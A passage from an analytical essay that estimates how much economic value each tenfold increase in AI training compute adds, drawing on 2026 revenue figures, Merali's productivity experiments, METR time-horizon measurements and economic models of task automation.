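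Outsiders mostly estimate training compute for 2026 from what a company's chips could have done. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that a developer devoted about 300 megawatts of data-centre capacity to one run. That powers roughly 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together perform about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Running them for three months at 40% of full speed gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar estimate from Anthropic's total supply of compute. He guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which found no reliable estimates for recent models. These numbers would be too high if the companies had used their chips for something else.

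In 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI told the news site Transformer that he expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Either developers got there a year early, the guesses for 2026 runs are too high, or those guesses include later stages of training that his forecast left out. Using OpenAI's and Anthropic's runs, the multiplier for the whole period is about 9 if the largest 2026 run used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It would be about 14 if that run used half as much compute and about 7 if it used twice as much.

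### The threshold from 2026 revenue

We can rerun the threshold calculation with revenue as the starting value. Going from $131 billion to $10 trillion a year means multiplying by about 76. The table takes 10²⁷ FLOP as the starting size of the largest training run.

| Multiplier *m* | OOMs needed | 20% threshold (training FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.8 × 10³³ |
| 3 | 3.9 | 8.8 × 10³⁰ |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.9 × 10²⁹ |
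| 9 | 2.0 | 9.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 16 | 1.6 | 3.7 × 10²⁸ |

With Davidson's multiplier of 2, the threshold is now more than four OOMs above his minimum of 3 × 10²⁸, because he supposed that the AI of 2022 could readily add $500 billion a year, and four years later the two leading companies sell about a quarter of that. With a multiplier of 9, which fits the revenue data, the threshold is 9.4 × 10²⁸, only about three times his minimum, because the much higher multiplier nearly offsets the much lower starting value.

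Using revenue for both the starting value and the multiplier removes only part of the mismatch in his calculation, because the $10 trillion target is still a potential value. AI could be able to do a fifth of all cognitive work years before customers pay $10 trillion for it.

Revenue over the next few years should narrow the range of plausible multipliers. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a 2028 run 1.3 OOMs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Combined revenue would then be about $320 billion with a multiplier of 2, $1.1 trillion with 5 and $2.3 trillion with 9. If revenue tripled every year from now on, it would reach about $1.2 trillion by late 2028, implying a multiplier of around 5.

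### Why revenue grows without bigger training runs

All of these multipliers are calculated as if growth in training compute caused all of the growth in revenue. Much of that revenue growth would have happened without the extra training compute, so the true multiplier is lower.

The most obvious other cause is adoption. Customers take time to find uses for a model, so revenue from it keeps rising after its training is finished. Revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, according to You and Bye. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. The number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September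 2026.

Nobody knows how much of the growth came from adoption, but the multiplier depends heavily on it. If adoption accounts for half of the 50-fold growth, measured in OOMs, then better models raised revenue only about sevenfold while the two companies' own runs grew by 1.8 OOMs. The multiplier would then be about 3 instead of 9. You and Bye ask whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption or whether the market for AI as a whole saturates. If new capabilities keep starting new waves, much of what looks like adoption is a delayed return to training.

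Some of the growth also came from new kinds of products. OpenAI earned a reported $28 million in 2022, when its models were a niche product for software developers. It then released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and by the end of 2023 it was earning at least $1 billion a year. You and Bye suspect that something similar happened in late 2025, when coding agents, which write and test software on their own, became good enough for companies to rely on. If so, part of the 7.5-fold growth in early 2026 was a one-time gain, and future growth depends on how many more times AI becomes good enough for a new kind of product.

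Algorithms improved over the same period. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, effective compute for the two companies' largest runs rose by about 3 OOMs between the start of 2024 and August 2026, and revenue grew about 3.7-fold per OOM of effective compute. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, revenue grew about 2.5-fold per OOM.

The shift to post-training also let models improve without larger runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that for a time, training reasoning models gave gains comparable to those from larger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost. Performance can also improve without any change to the model. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a public set of reasoning puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, from 13.3% to 38.3% by improving how the surrounding software manages its context and earlier reasoning, and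 the model produced a sixth as much text. Reasoning models and agents tend to produce more text per task than a chatbot. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by the amount of text they use, so a shift towards agents raises its revenue even without a larger training run.

Sales that OpenAI and Anthropic take from each other don't change their combined revenue, but sales they take from other competitors increase it. Some of their customers are also AI developers. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other laboratories that trained their models on Claude's answers.

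Training FLOP does not seem to be the main driver of revenue, since the largest known run of 2025 did not bring in much money by itself. That run, xAI's Grok 4, used more than three times the compute Epoch AI estimates for Claude Opus 4. Yet xAI's revenue run rate was below $1 billion a year in late 2025 or early 2026, when Anthropic's was about $9 billion. Transformer suggests that Grok 4 may have lacked the algorithmic improvements in which the other laboratories were investing heavily.

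### OpenAI's comparison of revenue with total compute

OpenAI has published the most direct comparison of revenue and compute. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), argues in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute". She measures compute by the electrical power of the data centres OpenAI uses.

| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualised revenue | Epoch AI's conversion to H100 chips |
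|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | more than $20 billion | 1.7 million |

OpenAI's compute, measured in power, grew 9.5-fold in two years while its revenue grew tenfold, so revenue was almost exactly proportional to power. Newer chips do more work per watt, so its computing capacity grew faster, about 17-fold. By that measure, revenue grew about 6.5-fold per OOM of compute, rather than about 10-fold.

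Neither number measures how much training compute grew, because most of OpenAI's chips answer customers' requests or run experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models. They also found small shares at two Chinese developers, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

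The compute that serves customers would track revenue even if nobody trained a larger model. If a company with one model doubled its customers, it would need about twice as many chips to serve them and would earn about twice as much, while its training FLOP stayed the same. Revenue also pays for compute, which explains some of the correlation. Friar describes a cycle in which revenue funds the next round of compute. She also believes OpenAI would have grown faster with more compute in those years, so its sales may have depended partly on how many data centres it had available.

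Anthropic's figures don't show the same proportionality. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was nearly 15 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. At that rate, revenue would grow nearly 90-fold per OOM of spending, compared with OpenAI's 10-fold per OOM of power. Spending and power are different measures, but a gap this large suggests that OpenAI's ratio describes only one company over two years, when it was selling much the same kind of product.

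### What revenue leaves out

A customer buys AI only if it seems worth more than it costs, so revenue understates the value of AI to its users. If a law firm pays $2,000 a year for a tool that saves it $20,000 of work, the developer's revenue is a tenth of the benefit, and the remaining $18,000 is the firm's surplus. Free versions and developers' own use of their models bring in almost no revenue. In September 2026, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code, and none of that work counted as revenue.

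If developers collect a constant share of the value they create, counting the rest raises the starting value but doesn't change the multiplier. If that share is a fifth, AI is already adding about $655 billion a year instead of $131 billion. At a multiplier of 5, this lowers the threshold by exactly one OOM, from 4.9 × 10²⁹ to 4.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The share of value that developers collect may well be changing, though. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. A customer who kept buying the same amount got the same value for a fifth of the price, so revenue from that customer fell while value-add did not. If competition keeps pushing prices down like this, the multiplier for revenue is lower than the one for value-add. Adoption has the opposite effect, and we don't know which effect is larger.

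The two companies' combined revenue is about 0.1% of world GDP, which was $118 trillion in 2025, and this is still too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in growth. GDP also leaves out most of the benefit that people get from free services. Mint reports that Anthropic's prospectus cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, which Anthropic considers probably too low. If the count starts in 2026, that averages about $3.75 trillion a year, nearly 30 times the two companies' current revenue. But Davidson distrusted this kind of source, and Anthropic chose to cite the forecast when it was about to sell shares.

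In Estrada (2026), *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*, OpenAI's Friar argues that organisations are using only a little of what AI can do. OpenAI profits if they buy more, but if she is right, the AI of 2026 could add far more than $131 billion a year, and the 20% threshold is closer than any calculation based on revenue would suggest.

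## How much do users and agents gain from each tenfold increase in training compute?

Revenue depends on a company's customer numbers and prices as well as the quality of its models. An experiment can isolate the effect of model quality by giving people the same tasks and assigning each person a model at random. Ali Merali, of Yale University's economics department, has run two such experiments. He registered both in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

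### Translators in 2024

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, hired 300 professional translators through the freelance sites Freelancer and Fiverr to translate six short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Everyone translated the first text alone so that Merali could measure their skill. They translated the other five with one of 13 language models, or alone if they were in the control group. Each translator earned $10 for finishing, plus $2 for every text that three professional graders scored at least 6 out of 7 on average.

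Translators without AI took about ten minutes per text, and those using any of the models took 31% less time. Among the AI users, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by 12.3%, raised the grade by 0.25 points and raised earnings per minute by 16.1%. The time fell by 21.1% per tenfold increase for the slower half of translators, compared with 4.9% for the faster half.

Merali calculated the 12.3% by dividing the 51 seconds that each OOM saved in his regression by the AI users' average time of 414 seconds. The regression assumes that each OOM saves the same number of seconds, which can't continue for long, since eight more OOMs would bring the time to about zero. When he ran it on the logarithm of time instead, which assumes a fixed percentage saving, the effect was smaller, at about 9% per OOM.

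### Consultants, analysts and managers in 2025

The second experiment covered a wider range of work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the research platform Prolific. Participants had to earn more than $40,000 a year and pass a screening survey that rejected about 90% of applicants. He randomly assigned each person to one of 13 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or to no AI at all.

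Each profession had three tasks, which took about 26 minutes on average. Managers, for example, had to correct an inaccurate report on whether a textile company should expand into Greece and write feedback to the analyst who drafted it. Merali paid $15 for an acceptable submission and $30 for one that an experienced professional graded at least 5 out of 7.

With any AI model, base pay per minute rose from $0.69 to $1.24, or 81%, and grades rose by 0.6 points. Including bonuses, pay per minute rose by 146%. AI users averaged about 1,500 seconds per task, 6% less than the control group's 1,600, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

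Average pay per minute can rise a lot without much change in average time because very fast submissions have a large effect on it. Suppose two people each finish a $15 task in 25 minutes, earning $0.60 a minute. If one instead takes 5 minutes and the other 45, the average time is still 25 minutes, but their average pay per minute is $1.67. The 81% is also measured against a baseline adjusted for profession and task. Without that adjustment, pay per minute rose from $0.98 to $1.47, or 50%.

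Merali regressed the logarithm of time taken on the logarithm of training compute to find the effect of scale, using only the people who had a model. The coefficient was −0.061, meaning each OOM cut the time by about 6%, but the standard error was 0.059, almost as large as the coefficient. The table converts his coefficients into percentages, with the 95% intervals that the standard errors imply.

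| Group | Change in time per OOM | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All AI users | −6% | −16% to +6% |
| Non-agentic tasks | −5% | −19% to +11% |
| Agentic tasks | −7% | −21% to +11% |
| Consultants | +6% | −18% to +37% |
| Data analysts | −9% | −24% to +9% |
| Managers | −9% | −25% to +10% |

Every interval includes zero, so the experiment can't show that larger models saved these professionals time, but it can't rule out the 9% found for translators either.

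Agentic tasks need several steps with outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it to someone. Merali found that AI helped much less with these, raising total pay by $0.34 a minute compared with $1.58 on other tasks. These figures compare having AI with not having it, and the table shows no sign that the gain per OOM differs between the two kinds of task. With each year of model progress, time fell by 10.7% on non-agentic tasks and 4.8% on agentic ones, but the gap nearly disappears when he controls for people's backgrounds and abilities. Participants used a text-only chat window with little access to tools, so the experiment probably understates what AI agents could do with the same tasks.

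### The ceiling on quality

Merali also had the models do the non-agentic tasks alone, and the same kind of expert graded the results. The average grade rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in training compute. The best models scored above 6 out of 7, compared with an average of 3.5 for people working without AI.

People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. They improved the output of weaker models but made the output of the strongest worse. The estimated slope for people with AI was −0.03 points per OOM, with an interval from about −0.33 to +0.27. That interval excludes the 0.51 points that models gained working alone, but includes the 0.25 points that translators gained in 2024.

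The effect of larger models on quality therefore depends on whether anyone edits their work. Grades for the models' own work were also noisy, and training compute explained only 9% of the variation.

### Splitting the gain between scale and algorithms

Newer models tend to have both more training compute and better algorithms. Merali estimated that each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8.3%. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over his sample, or 0.79 orders of magnitude (OOMs). At 6.1% per OOM, that growth accounts for 4.8 of the 8.3 points, and he attributes the other 3.5 to better algorithms. His headline estimate is that 56% of the gain came from compute and 44% from algorithms.

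This split is unreliable, even apart from the wide interval on the 6.1%, because it contains two errors that may not cancel. The regression on compute doesn't hold the release date fixed, so its estimate includes some gains from better algorithms. The yearly estimate includes the control group, which the compute estimate leaves out. Merali treats this group as having a model from November 2022, so part of the 8.3% is the benefit of having any AI.

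We can also estimate the split from how fast the inputs grow. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports that frontier training compute has grown about 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold. Measured in OOMs, compute then accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute. With fivefold growth in training compute and Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold for algorithms, compute's share is 41%. If we take its share as about half, the logarithmic gain per OOM of training compute across successive models overstates the gain from scale alone by roughly a factor of two.

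### What a straight line assumes

A straight-line fit of log time against log compute means that each OOM cuts the time by the same percentage. At 6% per OOM, halving the time would take more than 11 OOMs.

Such a line implies a constant percentage gain per OOM, but a value multiplier, *m*, that falls towards 1, because the time saved on a fixed task can't exceed 100%. The value AI adds to a fixed task is the time it saves, and *m* is the factor by which that saving grows with each OOM. If AI already saves 10% of the time on a task and the next OOM cuts the remaining 90% by 6%, the saving rises to 15.4%, and *m* is 1.54. If AI already saves 50%, the same 6% cut raises the saving only to 53%, and *m* is 1.06.

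The same calculation for the translators gives a multiplier of about 1.27. AI saved them 187 seconds per text on average, and another OOM of training compute saved 51 seconds more. For the 2025 experiment, the multiplier is between 1.6 and 1.9, although neither the saving nor its growth differs clearly from zero.

The multiplier would rise only if the line bent, with larger models saving time at a faster rate than smaller ones. The translation experiment covered just over two OOMs, so testing for a bend means comparing the slopes over the first and second OOMs. If the models were evenly spaced, each slope would have a standard error of about 0.10, compared with 0.036 for the whole range. The two slopes would have to differ by about 0.28, three times the overall slope, to be distinguishable from noise. The gain per OOM could have doubled halfway through, and Merali would probably have missed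 it. The 2025 experiment is too imprecise to measure even the slope, so it cannot detect a change in it.

Merali still extrapolates from the 81% gain in pay per minute. He assumes that tasks keep getting 8% faster each year and takes the fifth year as typical of the next decade, when workers would be 175% more productive on the tasks that AI affects. Those tasks are 19.9% of the economy, and labour is 57% of their cost, so he multiplies the three numbers and gets a 20% gain in US productivity. This is close to the 25% rise in GDP that Davidson expects from automating a fifth of cognitive work. But the formula, which Merali takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is meant to use the share of costs that AI saves, not the increase in productivity. Someone who is 175% more productive saves 64% of the time, which gives a gain of about 7%. The 81% starting point is also doubtful, for the reasons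 above.

A more serious limitation for estimating the threshold is that both experiments used tasks professionals could already do in less than an hour. If a larger model makes it possible to hand over a week's work, the time saved on a 26-minute report doesn't reflect that gain. Capturing it requires a measure of which tasks AI can do at all.

### Task length as a measure of capability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model would succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so their own working time is usually shorter.

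METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an AI agent several times and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. It is about four minutes for GPT-4 and about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the time horizon doubled every 218 days, a 3.2-fold increase per year.

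A simple way to relate time horizon to compute is to match METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates and fit a straight line on logarithmic axes. One such fit had a slope of 0.69, so ten times the compute corresponded to about five times the task length (10^0.69 ≈ 5). A fit to OpenAI's GPT models alone gave 3.2 times, but it had only four data points.

This doesn't show that compute caused the increase. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic axes. Time horizon would fit a line similarly well against algorithmic efficiency or the number of people working at AI companies. At the growth rates in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, attributing all the growth in time horizon to training compute gives a factor of 7 per OOM. Attributing it to compute and algorithms together gives a factor of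 3.1 per OOM of effective compute.

### Holding the algorithms fixed

A better test compares models that differ in size but were trained with essentially the same algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes this comparison within two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Together the models span about four orders of magnitude of training compute.

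Each OOM of training compute multiplied time horizon by about 2.8 (a log-log slope of 0.454). The slope was similar across model families and benchmarks, and a shared slope explained about 95% of the variation after an adjustment for models that had too little training data for their size. Because the algorithms were fixed, this is the best available estimate of the effect of scale alone. However, the sample had only 30 data points, and the time horizons for the Qwen models were inferred from scores on other benchmarks.

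If scale explains only part of the growth in time horizon, algorithms must account for the rest. The estimate therefore implies a 3.5-fold algorithmic improvement a year, with a very wide interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Time horizon rose slightly less per OOM among the largest models, contrary to Davidson's footnote, and a curve that allowed for this fitted the data better than a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues consider this weak evidence of diminishing returns. I wouldn't treat it as stronger, because the data come from only two families of open models.

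Whitfill and colleagues used the slope to forecast what would happen if developers' spending on compute slowed. They assume that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which also need compute. Time horizon then grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, they forecast that AI will reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If returns diminish as the better-fitting curve suggests, the delays get longer, and a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

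Their model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research, which has since become a serious omission. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that its models' benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and by October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If so, the gain per OOM of training FLOP has been rising at Anthropic because of better research, not because scale became more valuable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

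The time horizons of OpenAI's models also grew with little help from pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. In late 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well its models predict text after this stage. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Post-training and the shift to reasoning models account for nearly all the progress in that period. Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps in time horizon.

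### The newest time horizons

Time horizons have grown faster recently. Greenblatt estimated that they doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, but already considered this much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

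If Whitfill and colleagues' slope holds, going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours would take about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or a little over two years at the growth rates in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*.

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Since May 2026, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

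*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that affects every model equally also leaves the slope against compute unchanged. The slope would change if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether it had.

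Whether the trend line bends also depends on the choice of scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, describes the key idea of METR's method as measuring capability in human time, an outside scale that is easy to interpret. But a tenfold increase in task length may not be an equally large step for AI at every length. If going from 30 minutes to 5 hours were harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, a constant growth factor in task length per OOM of compute would hide a growing gain in capability.

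*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest results, which cover much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model heavily on work that a computer can check, such as code, but much less easily on choosing a research direction.

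### From benchmarks to paid work

Real work is messier than METR's tasks, and AI does worse at it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents finish the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could finish 23% of the time at least roughly doubled in seven months.

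Task lengths are much shorter at higher reliability. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it could be up to ten times as fast. Naam also finds that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts.

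Other tests come closer to measuring monetary value. OpenAI's GDPval gives models tasks from real occupations, and experts compare the results with a professional's work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, counts how many complete freelance projects with known prices the AI does well enough for a client to accept.

Scores on these tests could in principle give a value multiplier directly, but they are rarely published with the models' training compute. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026, its charts included what appears to be an internal second version of GDPval. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, most of the charts compare models' scores with their running cost. Running cost depends on chip prices and answer length as well as model size, so it is a poor substitute for training compute. Testing the Llama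 and Qwen families on GDPval would be more informative, because their sizes are public and their algorithms are fixed.

The closest existing substitute is Merali's grading of models working alone, which relates performance on paid tasks to training compute. His fitted line reaches a grade of 5, at which he doubled people's pay, at about 10²⁶ FLOP. A typical answer would earn $15 below that amount of compute and $30 above it. A steady gain in quality can therefore produce a sudden gain in earnings when customers pay only for work above a certain standard.

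### Small gains per task and fast revenue growth

The experiments found gains of 6% to 16% per tenfold increase in training compute, while revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew roughly ninefold or more. Both findings can be right because they measure different things.

Merali gave every participant the same fixed set of tasks, so his results leave out growth in users and uses, which also raises revenue. Suppose one OOM raises the time AI saves per task by 27%, as it did for the translators. If the number of users doubles over the same period, and each uses AI for twice as many tasks, the total time saved grows by a factor of 1.27 × 2 × 2, or about five. If customers pay a constant price for each hour saved, revenue also grows about fivefold.

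In the experiments, a person was also in charge of every task, and the people limited the quality of the results. The coding agents that probably drove much of the revenue growth in 2026 work for long stretches without anyone editing each step, so their users get more of the 0.51 points per OOM that the models gained on their own.

Davidson's threshold refers to potential value-add, so not all of the fivefold growth counts towards it. The new users could have used the old model, so doubling the number of users adds nothing. The extra tasks count only if the old model couldn't have done them profitably. In this example, *m* is 1.27 if the old model could have done all the extra tasks and about 2.5 if it could have done none. Davidson's 2 lies between these. Neither Merali's experiments nor METR's time horizons measure how many of the tasks that people now give to AI were beyond the previous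 generation of models.

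## Why might value-add per order of magnitude rise, and why might it fall?

Davidson's footnote doesn't explain why value-add per order of magnitude (OOM) might rise, but his report and later work by economists suggest several mechanisms that could raise it and others that would lower it. Many of the mechanisms for a rise would only make each OOM add more dollars than the last, which can happen even while the value multiplier *m* is falling. To lower the 20% threshold, a mechanism has to raise *m* itself before AI can do a fifth of cognitive work.

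### When people move to the remaining work

Davidson estimates that automating 20% of tasks would raise GDP by about 25%, assuming that workers move to the remaining tasks and AI keeps up in the automated ones. More generally, if AI automates a share *x* of tasks, Davidson treats 1/(1 − *x*) as the minimum factor by which output is multiplied.

Davidson's maximum allows for AI doing far more of the automated tasks than people did, since running another copy costs little. How much this helps depends on whether extra work on one task can make up for limited work on another. A thousand extra draft contracts add little if a lawyer still has to negotiate each one. The maximum is 1/(1 − *x*) raised to the power 1 − 1/ρ, where ρ (rho) measures how well tasks substitute for each other. His best guess, ρ = −0.5, gives a power of 3. If tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all, the power would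 be 1 and the maximum would equal the minimum.

| Share of tasks automated | Output, minimum | Value-add, minimum (share of original output) | Growth in that value-add since previous row | Output, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 25% | | 1.95 times |
| 40% | 1.67 times | 67% | 2.7-fold | 4.6 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 150% | 2.25-fold | 15.6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 400% | 2.7-fold | 125 times |

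At the minimum, going from 60% to 80% adds ten times as much output as going from 0% to 20%. But value-add grows by a similar factor at each step, so if each step took one OOM, *m* would dip slightly and then recover.

Below the 20% threshold, the formula gives even less support for a rising multiplier. If each OOM let AI do another 5% of tasks, value-add would go from 5.3% of output to 11.1%, 17.6% and 25%, and *m* would fall from 2.1 to 1.6 to 1.4. When AI does only a few tasks, few workers have moved to other tasks, so value-add is roughly proportional to the share of tasks AI does. For *m* to rise at this stage, that share has to grow by a larger factor with each OOM.

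An economy also could not reach the largest numbers in the table for some time. Davidson's full model includes work that only machinery and equipment can do. He guesses that unlimited AGI without additional capital would raise GDP about sixfold (about fourfold in his full report), so an economy would have to build a great deal of equipment before its output could grow 15-fold or 125-fold.

### Jobs that need nearly every step

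AI may add little to a job until it can do almost all of the work. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with a toy model of 100 small tasks. Each job needs 90 of them. Fitting AI into a workflow is hard, so nobody can use AI in a job until it can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks. AI learns the 100 tasks one at a time, in random order.

He doesn't work out the numbers, but the change would be sudden. No job benefits until AI can do 80 of the 100 tasks. Once it can do 90, every job benefits, because at most ten of those 90 can be irrelevant to any given job. AI is useful in 3% of jobs when it can do 86 tasks, 12% at 87, 34% at 88 and 71% at 89. It can fully automate only 10% of jobs at 99 tasks, and all of them at 100. If each OOM of compute taught AI ten more tasks, the first eight OOMs would add nothing and the ninth would make AI useful in every job.

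In this model the multiplier rises very steeply, but that doesn't lower the 20% threshold. Davidson uses the model to argue for a smaller FLOP gap, and gives the argument a weight of 4 out of 5. If the compute needed for full automation is fixed, a smaller gap raises the 20% threshold towards it. His footnote implies the opposite because there he starts from a value that AI already has and asks how fast it grows.

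AI already has considerable value, so the strict version of the model is wrong. For example, the translators in Merali's study worked faster with AI even though they remained in charge of every text. Davidson also notes that AI may let organisations restructure a job so that it needs different subtasks.

Economists have a more general version of this idea, the O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, traces it to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Some work is only acceptable if every part of it is right. For example, a program that mostly runs is of little use. In this theory, the quality of the whole is therefore the product of the qualities of the parts.

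For example, suppose a job has ten steps and each OOM halves the chance that AI gets a step wrong. If the error rate per step goes from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%, the chance of getting the whole job right goes from 0.6% to 11%, 35%, 60% and 78%. The second and third OOMs add the most percentage points. But each OOM multiplies the chance of success by less than the one before (18, 3.3, 1.7 and 1.3), because AI starts out almost useless and any improvement is large by comparison.

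Multiplication alone can't make the multiplier rise. That also takes something else, such as a threshold below which using AI isn't worthwhile. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find such thresholds in a model where workers divide their time among tasks whose qualities multiply. Automating one task gives workers more time for the others, which changes the value of automating them. As a result, a firm may have to automate several tasks at once or none, even if the AI improves smoothly.

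Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, get a similar result from the labour needed to check AI's work. When AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last output instead of every step's output. A longer chain therefore saves more labour, but every step in it has to succeed.

Suppose a job has two steps that each take a worker 20 minutes, and checking an AI's output takes 10 minutes whether the AI did one step or both. If the output is wrong, the AI tries again. The table ignores the AI's own running time.

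| Chance that AI gets each step right | Chance that both are right | Worker's time on the job | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 25% or less | 40 minutes (or no gain from AI) | 0 |
| 60% | 36% | 28 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 70% | 49% | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 64% | 16 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 81% | 12 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 100% | 100% | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

Improving the AI from 20% to 50% saves the worker nothing, but the next few improvements save a lot. After that, the gains shrink because the worker still has to check the result.

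Demirer and colleagues tested their model on documented business processes and on lists of occupational tasks, combined with data on how people use Anthropic's models. AI did consecutive steps far more often than it would by chance. People were also more likely to give AI a step if AI was doing the steps next to it. These results support the idea that chains of steps done by AI matter, but the data come from one period, so they don't show whether value jumps when AI improves.

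The economist Philip Trammell gives another reason why automating the first half of a job might add less value than automating the second. In an example from Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), a programmer spends half her time writing code and half debugging it. An AI takes over the writing, but she is half as productive at debugging code she didn't write. Debugging now takes all her time, so the AI saves her no time unless it can debug too. Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* generalises this to any group of tasks where doing one makes a worker better at the others. Automating the first few tasks then adds little or no output, and automating the rest adds much more.

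A single job can therefore go from no gain to a large gain within one OOM, but the multiplier for the whole economy depends on whether many jobs do so within the same OOM. If accounting, nursing and architecture make that jump at different levels of compute, the total gain rises fairly smoothly. The jobs Davidson describes change together because they share most of their subtasks, but nobody has measured how much the subtasks of real jobs overlap.

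### Training once and running many copies

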